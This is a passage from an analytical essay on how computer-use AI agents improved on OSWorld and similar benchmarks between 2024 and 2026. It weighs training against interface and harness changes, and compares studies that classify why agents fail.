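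Erdil shortened his forecast more gradually. In late 2023 he estimated that an AI able to do any remote job was about 40 years away, and by the conversation with Barnett he had cut this to 30. He gave Patel an even earlier date of around 2045. The laboratories' revenue, which grew faster than he had expected, influenced him most. He thought revenue was a better guide than mathematics scores to whether models could do paid work.

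Patel largely kept his view and gave a new argument for it in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He points to the companies that build environments where models practice navigating a browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they may ever need. He argues that if the laboratories expected their models to learn on the job soon, they would have little reason to pay for this practice. A month earlier, Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, had told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

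Patel's inference is suggestive, but there are other reasons to build such environments. He concedes that teaching a common tool once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately, and Dario Amodei argues that varied practice produces skills that transfer. Patel's stronger point concerns skills that no AI laboratory would think to teach. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. But each biology laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist makes many such small judgements every week, so a separate training run for each would cost more than it saved.

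Even before December, some readers thought the sceptics were too pessimistic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that missing context and certain details of computer use were holding agents back outside coding more than a lack of intelligence was. He thought anyone who put in the work could solve much of this quickly.

### Bringing an ability out or putting it in

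Defenders of the access view can reply that the training may only bring out capability the model already has. Patel made this argument to Besiroglu and Erdil. He said that turning a text predictor into a good chatbot took perhaps 1% more computation and that reasoning had also come from a small fraction of the total, and he asked why computer use should be different.

Besiroglu answered that the last step always looks small once the earlier ones have been taken. In 2015 a reasoning model would have seemed out of reach, because nobody had the trillions of words of training data, the hardware or the efficient models it needed. He expected that whatever unlocked agency would look fairly simple afterwards, but might still take years of supporting work. He also pointed out that people could have called AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, a small general intelligence that only needed to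 learn some text. Erdil added that attempts to extend that approach to mathematics didn't work well.

The AlphaZero comparison shows that an impressive system can be a dead end, but a language model starts with far broader knowledge than a system that has only played board games. Besiroglu's point about hindsight is harder to answer. It means that needing only a small amount of final training is poor evidence that the model had the ability all along, unless we also know what it could do just before that training.

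One way to find out whether an untrained model already has an ability is to let it try many times, as the Tsinghua study did with reasoning problems. This test doesn't work on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a hundred steps about once in 38,000 attempts, so a thousand failures in a row would prove very little. Testing individual steps makes more sense. A researcher can take a failed attempt, restore the computer to its state just before the action that caused the failure, and ask the untrained model, in words, what is wrong and what to do next. If the model answers correctly but does something else when left to act, it already had the knowledge, and training has to connect that knowledge to action. If it can't answer even with a clear picture of the screen and the relevant history, any training that fixes the problem has taught it something.

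How far the improvement spreads is just as informative. If a model trained to check its work in spreadsheets then also checks it in an image editor, its developers have probably released a general habit, but if it improves only in spreadsheets, they have taught it a skill specific to that program. The comparison is valid only if the harness and the step budget are the same before and after training.

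### What should happen if the sceptics are right

If deeper deficits remain, agents should keep failing even after their clicking becomes almost perfect. An agent might still put the right figure in the wrong month's column and carry on. Giving the same model commands and text instead of a screen should not fix such errors, just as working in text did not fix the problems with Patel's transcripts.

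Random slips alone would make an agent fail more often on longer tasks, so evidence of a deeper deficit has to come from how fast its success rate falls. An agent that completes 95% of ten-step tasks should complete about 60% of hundred-step tasks if the steps are equally hard and its risk of failure per step stays constant. A figure well below 60% would suggest that the agent has a problem specific to long tasks.

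Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR that when a model succeeds half the time overall on a set of tasks, mostly coding, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. If every failure were a random slip, tasks of similar length would mostly fall in the middle group. The tasks the model never completes look more like gaps in ability, provided it has the access it needs and the checker works.

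Finally, further training should raise scores much more than a new harness does, with the largest gains in software the model has practised on. Besiroglu described a test that a model could not pass just by practising on particular programs. He would change his mind substantially if a model could download an arbitrary new video game, released after its training ended and with no tutorials online, and finish it.

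## What raised the scores from 12% to above the human baseline

Scores on OSWorld started at 12.24% in April 2024 and kept rising for more than two years. This is the pattern expected by critics of the access view, who think models had to learn the work through successive rounds of training. If the access view were right and models mainly lacked a screen and a mouse, scores should have jumped when developers supplied them and then levelled off.

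The data in the table below come from the original paper, the developers' announcements, Yutori's copy of the official results, and Steel.dev's leaderboard of published scores.

| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | Best agent in the original paper | 12.24% | Original tasks, 15 steps, accessibility tree |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | Original tasks, screenshots only; 22.0% with more steps |
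| January 2025 | Operator's model | 38.1% | Original tasks; 32.6% with 50 steps |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | Repaired tasks, 100 steps |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | Repaired tasks |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Repaired tasks |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Repaired tasks, 100 steps, can run code |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Repaired tasks, 100 steps, screenshots only |
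| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 86.1% | Repaired tasks |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 82.0% | Repaired tasks |

XLANG Lab repaired the test's tasks partway through this period, in July 2025, which could have made the test easier. One comparison suggests that the repairs made little difference. Operator's model scored 32.6% with 50 steps on the original tasks, and the version that OpenAI later offered to developers scored 31.3% with 50 steps on the repaired ones. This is only a rough check, because OpenAI may have altered the model in between.

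In the official results, the first system to pass the students' 72.36% did so in December 2025. It combined Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and chose the best of ten attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the same mark in February 2026 without a second model or a choice among attempts, but only by about one task.

Since the middle of 2026, the leading single models have all scored around 85%. Differences of a point mean little, because most entries in the official table come from a single run and scores vary between runs. When Simular, a company that builds agents, ran one of its systems ten times, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Developers have begun to move to a harder successor test, OSWorld 2.0. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical report published with the model, gives a score for OSWorld 2.0 instead of the original test. Anthropic later reported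 that Claude Fable 5.1 fully completes 41.7% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

### The interface hardly changed

The models in the original 2024 experiments could already look at a screenshot, move the mouse and type. Models in the main official ranking, which Xie and colleagues test themselves under uniform settings, still have only that access. If anything, access has narrowed, because the best agent in the original paper could read the accessibility tree and Claude Fable 5 could not.

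These official runs allow a rough breakdown of the 74-point rise from 12.24% to 86.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 27.1% with a 15-step limit, about 15 points more than the best agent in the original paper with the same limit. Raising the limit to 100 steps brought its score to 35.6%, a gain of 8.5 points. Claude Fable 5, with the same kind of access and the same 100-step limit, scored 86.0%, about 50 points higher. So about 65 points came with changes of model and 8.5 with the higher step limit.

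The split depends on the starting model, because newer models gain more from extra steps. Neither Claude 3.7 Sonnet nor Claude Sonnet 4 did any better with 100 steps than with 50. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 58.1% to 62.9% over the same range, finishing 20 points above its 15-step score. A larger step budget helps only an agent that can keep doing useful work, so some of the apparent benefit of extra steps comes from improvement in the model.

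One change in access was higher image resolution. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview accepted images up to 1,568 pixels along a side, while Claude Mythos 5 accepts up to 2,576, enough to take in the test's 1,920-pixel screen without shrinking it. Yet Mythos Preview scored 85.4% and Mythos 5 scored 85.0% under the same conditions, so the higher resolution made no visible difference.

The other is memory, since Fable 5 ran with a context window of a million tokens. That should matter little here, because a typical task on this test takes about 30 steps, and the screenshots from that many steps would fit in the 200,000-token windows that models had in 2024.

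### What training on computer tasks added

Open models provide the clearest evidence about the effect of training, because outsiders can test them before and after it. OpenCUA, a project of the University of Hong Kong and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained existing models that could read images on more than 20,000 recordings of people using computers. In official runs with 100 steps, the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL scored 5.0% before this training and 45.0% after it. The 32-billion-parameter version went from 3.9% to 34.8%.

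Both starting scores are below the 8% that an agent could get by declaring every task impossible. These models had full access to the interface but almost no ability to use it, which rules out the strong form of the access argument for them, though not the modest form. Some of the gain probably came from simple habits, such as writing actions in the right format and continuing after the first action. Sholto Douglas expects models to pick up such habits quickly.

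However, scores kept rising for developers who continued training. An early version of ByteDance's UI-TARS, a family of models trained for computer use, scored 27.1%, a version from July 2025 scored 41.8%, and one from September scored 53.1%. EvoCUA, from the Chinese company Meituan, is trained on tasks that software generates, along with the checkers that grade them. Two versions entered the official table two weeks apart, scoring 50.3% and then 56.7%, both with 50 steps. If a little training were enough to release an already complete ability, these gains should have tailed off sooner.

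A comparison between two OpenAI models points the same way. OpenAI trained the model behind Operator to use computers, whereas the company's o3 was a much stronger reasoner released without that specialisation. Operator's model did better at every step budget:

| Step limit | Operator's model | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 31.3% | 17.2% |
| 100 | 30.5% | 23.0% |

o3 did not win easily, as it should have if computer use were mostly general reasoning. But it improved steadily as its budget grew, which suggests that it often had a workable plan and needed many tries to carry it out.

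By 2026, a fairly small model with specialised training could match a far more general one on OSWorld. H Company's Holo3 has 35 billion parameters and uses only about 3 billion of them at a time. It scored 80.4% in April, above the 78.7% that Anthropic lists for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 would still be the better choice for legal or analytical reasoning. So either OSWorld requires much less general competence than office work does, or good training can make up for a shortage of it on short tasks.

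### What the underlying model added

The same OpenCUA results show that training doesn't work equally well on every model. The project's smallest trained model, which also uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, reached 17.7% with 100 steps, up from 10.3% for the Moonshot model it started from. The trained models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 26.6%, 34.8% and 45.0%. The training was similar throughout, so the starting model's existing abilities must have mattered a great deal. The access view is right to that extent, because a larger model has more knowledge of software and more general skill for the training to build on.

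This also means that the scores can't be split into a fixed number of points from the base model and a fixed number from training. Nearly all of the advantage of size appeared only after training. Before training, the 72-billion-parameter model scored only about a point more than the 32-billion one, and less than the much smaller Moonshot model. After training, it led them by 10 and 27 points respectively.

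The division is even less certain for the models at the top of the table, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba improve the base model and the computer-use training together and don't publish results for one without the other. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 62.9% four months later under the same conditions. Outsiders can't tell how much of that increase, the largest between successive Claude models in the official runs, came from computer-use training.

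One result from outside office software suggests that general improvement played a part. Claude's two days in Mount Moon had become a standard example of a model that knows what to do but can't do it. Its later attempts at Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the same game, went badly even with a harness that supplied extra tools, but Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed from raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. This isn't the test that Besiroglu proposed, since FireRed is an old game with plenty of walkthroughs, but it removes the sceptics' best-known example.

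### The same model in a better harness

The direct way to look for unused ability is to keep the model fixed and change what surrounds it. Several teams have published such comparisons, with gains ranging from a couple of points to a doubling of the score.

| Model | What changed | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | A second model finds the controls | 23.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A start-up's agent software, with code | 72.1% | 81.5% |
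| Claude Mythos Preview | Zoom repaired, longer turns | 79.6% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (OSWorld 2.0) | Several actions per turn | 13.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (OSWorld 2.0) | Several actions per turn | 18.5% | 20.6% |

The o3 result is the best evidence for the access view. o3 decides what to do, and Jedi-7B, a small model trained to locate controls on a screen, works out where to click. With only 15 steps, the pair scored 42.4%, against 9.1% for o3 alone. Since o3 was the same in both cases, much of its apparent inability to use a computer was difficulty finding where to click. Jedi-7B did need training, but locating controls is a narrow skill, and the training didn't change o3's planning or its knowledge of software.

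More elaborate agents built around o3 reached 56.0%, which was close to the state of the art in the summer of 2025 but still 30 points below what Claude Fable 5 later scored by itself. So accurate clicking let o3 use a large amount of ability it already had, but further gains required a more capable model.

The Mythos Preview result shows how easily a test can understate a model's ability. Anthropic explained the change in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. It had fixed a bug in the zoom action that appeared when the model sent several actions at once, and had raised the limit on what a model could write in one turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. After rerunning earlier models, Anthropic concluded that it had been underreporting scores on this test across its model families. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 78.5% under the new conditions, six points above its official result.

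Anthropic made both changes together, so it's impossible to tell which helped more. The zoom repair improved the model's access to the interface by giving it a better view of the screen. The longer turn gave it room to think before acting, which was a separate item on Aschenbrenner's list of constraints. At its highest effort setting, a model may write so much that a tight limit could cut it off before it issued an action.

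Sending several actions per turn helped less than it appears to in the table. *OSWorld 2.0* has only 108 tasks, so Claude Opus 4.7 completed about five more tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 about two more. The paper also reports partial scores, the average share of each task's checks that an agent passes. Opus 4.7's partial score went from 49.1% to 48.9%, while Opus 4.8's rose from 49.3% to 54.8%. Both models carried out far more actions in roughly half as many turns, at about the same cost. This made them faster, which is useful in a product even if they complete few extra tasks.

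Pointer, a start-up whose software lets the model run code as well as click, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score to 81.5% in May 2026. In June, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 81.2% in the company's own harness. Developers of agent software can often get the next model's performance out of the current one, but so far the next model has soon arrived and done nearly as well with a simpler set-up.

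Setting o3 aside, a better harness has typically added between five and ten points to the score of a model that already uses computers well. On these figures, the sceptics were right that training would do more than the harness, but they underestimated how much the harness would matter. A six-point gain near the top of the scale removes more than a quarter of the remaining failures. Mythos Preview, for example, failed about 20% of tasks before the repair and about 15% after it.

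### Choosing the best of ten attempts

Simular's Agent S3 raises scores by running each task ten times on separate copies of the machine. A language model then compares accounts of what each attempt changed and picks one to submit. With GPT-5 attempting the tasks, single attempts succeeded 62.6% of the time and the chosen attempts 69.9%. The December 2025 system that first passed the human score used the same method.

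Seven points is a small return on ten attempts. If GPT-5 had an equal and independent chance of 62.6% on every task, at least one of ten attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.626)¹⁰ ≈ 0.9999

The real result is far lower, perhaps because the judge often passes over a successful attempt or because the agent fails the same tasks every time. The published scores don't separate these explanations. To the extent that the agent does fail the same tasks every time, the result fits METR's rule of thumb that models fail a fair share of tasks however often they try, and repeated attempts can't release an ability that doesn't appear in any of them.

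The method also depends on being able to discard nine of its ten attempts, which works in a virtual machine but not when an agent is sending emails or placing orders. The scores for Claude Fable 5 and the other single models come from first attempts, so this technique explains none of the rise to 86%. It mattered mainly in late 2025, when it let agents pass the human baseline a couple of months before a single model did.

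### What a score of 86% measures

OSWorld tests whether an agent can complete tasks on a computer, and many of those tasks don't depend entirely on the graphical interface. Epoch AI reviewed them in 2025 and estimated that an agent could do about 15% with only a terminal, the window in which a user types commands. In roughly another 30%, scripts could replace much of the clicking. An agent that programs well can therefore avoid much or all of the graphical work in nearly half the tasks.

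OSWorld's main official ranking excludes agents with a separate channel for running code, but an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still run code by typing it into the Ubuntu test machine's terminal. Models became much better at programming between 2024 and 2026, so some of the rise in OSWorld scores probably comes from improved coding ability. That doesn't matter to someone who wants a spreadsheet corrected, but it makes the scores weaker evidence that models have learned to work through menus and buttons.

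Some scores may also reflect training on the test. The tasks and their checkers have been public since 2024, and Xie and colleagues designed the environment for training agents as well as testing them. In October 2025 a start-up called The AGI Company announced a score of 76.26% for its OSAgent, when the best single model from a major laboratory scored 61.4%. Steel.dev notes that the company had trained OSAgent by reinforcement learning on OSWorld's virtual machines and on its own practice websites. The official results of August 2026 don't include OSAgent. An agent that has made thousands of attempts with the same programs and settings has an advantage it wouldn't have on an unfamiliar computer, even if it never practised on the test questions.

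Live websites offer one check on whether skills practised in familiar environments carry over to ordinary browsing, because no developer controls them. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave agents 300 tasks on 136 real sites and had people judge the results. Developers had been reporting success rates near 90% on an older web test, but most agents completed only about 30% of the new tasks, and the best, Operator, completed 61%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported about 93% on the same tasks for GPT-5.4, which used only screenshots. At least some of the skill therefore carried over.

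It doesn't seem to have carried over equally for every model. Four models that the OSWorld team tested on both the old benchmark and its successor had almost the same score on the old one:

| Model | OSWorld, repaired tasks | OSWorld 2.0, fully completed | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 2.8% | 21.5% |
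| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest of the four models on the old test, but on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0 it passed nearly twice as many checks as any of the others. The conditions weren't identical, since Claude used its own action format and Qwen ran without extended reasoning. But a gap that wide between models with nearly equal scores on the older benchmark means that it had stopped measuring something important. The other three may have trained more narrowly on short desktop tasks, or they may be worse at staying coherent over a long task. Their total scores can't distinguish these explanations, because only the records of individual attempts show where each model went wrong.

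## Where agents fail: perception, planning or recovery

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, checking whether the agent had really failed and, if so, which error ruined the attempt and what kind of error it was. The audit traced most of the genuine failures to bad plans or to agents not noticing that an action had done nothing, and few to misplaced clicks.

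That is roughly what the sceptics predicted. But researchers who use other rules to decide where an attempt went wrong get quite different shares.

### How to locate a failure

Because checkers and tasks can be faulty, Dong and colleagues first sort recorded failures into four groups: failures by the agent, mistakes by the checker, broken tasks, and attempts whose records contain too little information to judge. They diagnose only the agent's failures.

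Whether an agent's attempt counts as a failure depends partly on convention. In *OSReward*, a study of how well AI models judge agents' work, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) told their annotators to fail any agent that gave a correct answer without finding or confirming it on the computer. A script that checks only the answer would pass that agent.

An agent's decisive error often comes long before anything looks wrong. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the root-cause step as the earliest action that the agent never undoes and without which it could still have completed the task. Suppose an agent reads a wage from the wrong year's tax return at step 14, copies it into a report at step 40 and emails the report at step 60. A person would notice the mistake in the email, but the root cause is step 14. If the agent had noticed the wrong year and corrected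 the figure, step 14 would not be the root cause.

Annotators then assign the error to a stage of the agent's work. In Dong and colleagues' scheme, a planning failure means the agent broke an instruction, kept returning to plans that couldn't work, or relied on a feature that doesn't exist. An execution failure means it intended something sensible but chose the wrong control, gave a tool faulty input, or lost information it had already found. A feedback failure means it stopped too early, checked its work badly or not at all, or kept repeating an action that had no effect.

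### Twenty-seven clicks on one button

One agent in the audit was working in ServiceNow, a program companies use to manage internal requests. It clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The agent failed, but two careful annotators could disagree about why.

If the agent wrote before each click that the full list was about to appear, one annotator could conclude that opening the full list was a sensible plan but that the agent hadn't noticed its clicks were doing nothing. Dong and colleagues classify this attempt as that kind of feedback failure. If the agent instead wrote that the list was still empty and that it would try again, another annotator could call this a planning failure, because the agent had noticed the problem but had no other idea. If the agent had misspelled a search term ten steps earlier, that typing error would be the root cause of the 27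 clicks.

Dong and colleagues count repetition as a planning failure when the agent can't come up with an alternative, and as a feedback failure when it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its actions have no effect. The screenshots look the same in both cases, so annotators have to rely on the agent's written reasoning, which may be brief and may not reflect what led to the click.

An agent that hasn't noticed that the screen is unchanged needs a different remedy from one that has noticed but is out of ideas. A harness could compare consecutive screenshots and warn the agent that nothing had changed, but this would help only the first agent. Dong and colleagues suggest scanning records for repeated actions on an unchanged screen, which requires no AI model, but they haven't tested how accurate the scan is. Some repetition is reasonable, since slow pages also stay unchanged for a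 while.

### The audit's sample and its wrong verdicts

Of the 150 attempts, 93 come from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent records published in April 2025. The other 57 come from three unnamed agents run on the repaired version of OSWorld. Most of the sample is therefore older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much older than the models that now score above 80% on OSWorld.

Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently judged all 150 attempts from the full records, including the screenshots. They disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 cases, almost half. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 attempts and 30 others that the models had agreed on, without seeing the models' answers or each other's. Where the two groups agreed, their answer became the final label, and a majority vote settled the rest. The remaining 46 attempts kept the models'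 shared label.

The final labels show that 23 of the 150 recorded failures, or 15.3%, were wrong:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Checker rejected a valid result | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
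| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In WebArena, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker marked the answer wrong. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. XLANG Lab spent two months repairing OSWorld but evidently didn't remove all such faults.

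The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the figures for single benchmarks are much less certain. The result also depends on the judge. On the 104 attempts that all four judges labelled, one judge considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and another 20.2%. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, each AI judge changed 12 or 13 of its verdicts, and together they caught far fewer of the checkers' mistakes.

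Successes wrongly recorded as failures become a bigger problem as agents improve. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and its checkers reject good work on five of them. An agent that scores 50% has 50 recorded failures, and those five make up 10% of them. An agent that scores 85% has 15 recorded failures, and the same five make up a third. Anyone who studies current models' failures without rechecking them may therefore blame the agents for many of the benchmark's faults. Checkers can also pass bad work, but Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so they couldn't measure how often that happens.

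### What went wrong in the genuine failures

After setting aside the wrong verdicts and the five unclear cases, Dong and colleagues had 122 genuine failures:

| Stage | Failures | Share | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification and feedback | 48 | 39.3% | 36 repeated an action with no effect, 8 stopped early, 4 checked badly or not at all |
| Planning and specification | 43 | 35.2% | 20 kept returning to failed plans, 18 broke an instruction, 5 relied on an imaginary feature |
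| Execution and grounding | 17 | 13.9% | 9 chose the wrong place or control, 6 gave a tool faulty input, 2 lost earlier information |
| Ambiguous | 8 | 6.6% | The record fits more than one stage |
| Other | 6 | 4.9% | The failure fits none of the three stages |

Dong and colleagues found that only nine failures, about 7%, began with the agent choosing the wrong place or control. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found inaccurate clicks in three quarters of failures. Some of the difference must come from agents clicking more accurately, but Xie and colleagues counted every failure that contained a bad click, while Dong and colleagues counted only those in which a bad click was the earliest decisive error.

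The order of the top two stages means little, because planning would become the largest category if annotators moved three of the 36 repeated actions into it. Those repeated actions and the 20 planning loops together make up nearly half of all genuine failures, and the rule that separates them is the same one that makes the 27 clicks hard to classify.

Annotators could easily differ by that much. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

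κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The AI judges gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the attempts. Most verdicts were "genuine failure", so chance alone would produce about 75% agreement, and kappa was 0.71. For the type of failure, it was only 0.41. On the 104 attempts that people also reviewed, kappa was 0.59 between the two human groups and 0.19 to 0.32 between a human group and an AI judge. Those 104 include every case on which the AI judges disagreed, so agreement on a typical sample would probably be higher.

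The small share for execution is more reliable. Even if all 14 ambiguous and unclassified failures were execution failures, execution would account for only a quarter of the total. The access view's prediction that the remaining failures would mostly be slips at the interface looks wrong, at least for these older agents. However, many of the feedback failures involve an agent that received an accurate screenshot and didn't respond to it properly, which other researchers reasonably call a failure of perception.

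### The same question in other samples

*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison. It labels 204 failed OSWorld attempts, 144 by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30 each by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5. Annotators chose among five categories by asking, for example, whether the agent had misunderstood what was visible, or had known what to do but done it to the wrong target. They put 110 failures (54%) under "task reasoning and control", which covers choosing, following and revising a plan. Because this category includes misjudged progress and failed self-correction, it covers much of what Dong and colleagues call feedback.

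Zhang and colleagues' annotators agreed much more often. Before any discussion, they chose the same category for 94.6% of the attempts and the same root-cause step for 85.8%. They were checking the same diagnoses proposed by an AI model, which may have raised their agreement. Models were poor at diagnosis. The best tool for classifying Claude's failures matched the human annotators' category 61% of the time and their exact step 29% of the time.

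*OSReward* covers more kinds of software. Its 1,019 attempts, 579 of them failures, come from agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models working on websites, Android phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Sun and colleagues recognise four types of failure:

- In a reasoning-and-planning error, the agent perceives the situation correctly but forms a bad plan. This type includes stopping early and repeating actions in a loop.
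- In an action error, the plan and the target are right, but the agent gets the coordinates, keystrokes or command format wrong.
- In a perception error, the agent misreads text, imagines a control or misses something such as an error message.
- In a memory error, it forgets or contradicts something it learned earlier in the attempt.

In *OSReward*, annotators could give a failed attempt several tags, and they tagged 86% of failures with a planning error. For example, an agent that misreads a price and then stops before finishing the order gets both a perception tag and a planning tag. The planning error may not have come first or done the most damage, so the 86% is not directly comparable with the 35.2% in Dong and colleagues' audit.

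Sun and colleagues also tested 27 models as judges of whether an agent had succeeded. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while giving the judge a different selection of screenshots changed only 5 to 7%. On the hardest cases, the judges caught planning failures more often than perception or action failures, because bad plans are visible in the text. A model that relies this heavily on the agent's account will probably also overlook misread screens when diagnosing why an agent failed.

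*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, November 2026) tests the newest models on tasks built around smart glasses. The agent sees video of what the wearer sees and gets requests such as adding "the tortillas I'm using" to a shopping cart. It carries out these requests on simulated copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. Some tasks change partway through, either because the wearer revises the request or because the video shows that an earlier choice was wrong.

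Four models failed 807 attempts, and Chen and colleagues identified a cause for 604 of them, mostly by using an AI judge:

| Type of failure | Meaning | Failures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linking | Choosing an item that doesn't fit the request, or rejecting one that does | 297 | 49.2% |
| Intent | Guessing what an unclear request refers to, or following an outdated one | 194 | 32.1% |
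| Perception | Acting on a visual detail that the video contradicts | 66 | 10.9% |
| State control | Making an invalid action, or failing to make the needed change on the website | 41 | 6.8% |
| Verification | Making a mistake at completion, such as undoing correct work | 6 | 1.0% |

Here, too, operating the website caused few of the failures, partly because the tasks typically require only around ten actions but a good deal of work to figure out which product or video the wearer means. Verification accounts for a tiny share of failures because the category is narrow. For example, an agent that buys the wrong tortillas without checking its choice counts as a linking failure.

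Hu and colleagues analysed 619 failures on tasks that take about 60 steps. They attribute 36.1% to perception, 23.5% to termination, 21.2% to planning and 19.1% to execution.

### Why the shares disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Under the published rules, the agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times could end up in a different category in almost every study:

| Study | Likely label | Reason |
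| --- | --- | --- |
| Dong and colleagues | Feedback | The agent didn't notice that its action had no effect |
| Sun and colleagues | Planning | Loops count as planning errors |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reasoning and control | The category covers failed self-correction |
| Hu and colleagues | Perception | The category covers actions that don't produce the intended change |
| Chen and colleagues | State control | The category covers execution errors that the agent doesn't recover from |

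Hu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent believed a command was still running in a terminal that was visibly idle. The agent waited 96 times in a row until it ran out of steps. They classify this as a perception failure because the agent misread the state of the program. Dong and colleagues would probably call it a feedback failure.

"Perception" is the most misleading of these labels. Of the 36.1% that Hu and colleagues assign to it, only 13.8 points are misreadings of the screen itself, either of a detail or of the state of a program. Another 12.6 points are actions that had no useful effect, and 9.7 are misjudgements of how much work remained. Hu and colleagues count clicking in the wrong spot as an execution failure, though many people would also call it a problem of perception. Dong and colleagues have no separate category for perception, so they have to classify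 misread screens under other categories.

Task length also affects where agents fail. An OSWorld task takes about 30 actions, half as many as one of Hu and colleagues' tasks. Longer tasks give an agent more requirements to forget and more chances to stop too early. OSWorld 2.0 likewise emphasises lost constraints and missing checks in its hour-long tasks. Clicking accuracy matters more in a short task with one small target.

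The choice of models may matter most, because weak models fail more often and so make up more of a pooled sample. In *EgoUseBench*, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-27B account for 451 of the 604 labelled failures, while the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Terra, accounts for 39. Linking was Kimi's most common problem, at 59% of its failures. For Terra, linking made up 18% of failures and intent 59%, so the pooled figures are a poor guide to how the best model fails.

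An even clearer example is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model that Chen and colleagues tested separately. All 598 of its labelled failures were in state control. Adding it and two other models to the sample raises state control from 6.8% of failures to 51%. Hu and colleagues' figures have a similar bias, since more than three quarters of the failures come from three open models that complete at most 18% of the tasks. Sceptics who cite a pooled share as evidence of current agents' limits may be describing models that few companies would use.

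### Changing one part and keeping the rest

An attempt can also contain several errors, each serious enough to ruin it, and a method that looks for the earliest one misses the others. Better definitions of the labels wouldn't fix this.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and misses an essential click in 10 of them. In the other 90, it forgets a requirement in 36 and succeeds in 54. An annotator would attribute 10 of the 46 failures, or 22%, to clicking. But if the agent would also forget a requirement in 40% of the first 10 tasks, as it does in the other 90, perfect clicking would rescue only six of them. That would remove 13% of the failures, while fixing the forgetting would remove 78%.

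Better evidence comes from replacing one component, keeping everything else the same and counting how many failures disappear. A researcher might give the agent a tool that always clicks where the agent intends, or hand it a correct plan. This method also avoids guessing the agent's reasons from what it wrote.

Pairing o3 with Jedi-7B, which chose where to click, comes close to this test for grounding. With 100 steps, more accurate clicking removed more than a third of o3's failures on OSWorld. In Dong and colleagues' audit, a much smaller share of failures began with a misplaced click, but o3 had no specialised training in computer use. Researchers would have to test each model this way, since one that already clicks accurately has less to gain.

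*OS-MAP* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the general model GPT-4o planned and a specialised model found the controls. Such pairs did significantly better than general models working alone, but one still completed only 4.6% of the benchmark's tasks, so accurate clicking was far from enough for GPT-4o.

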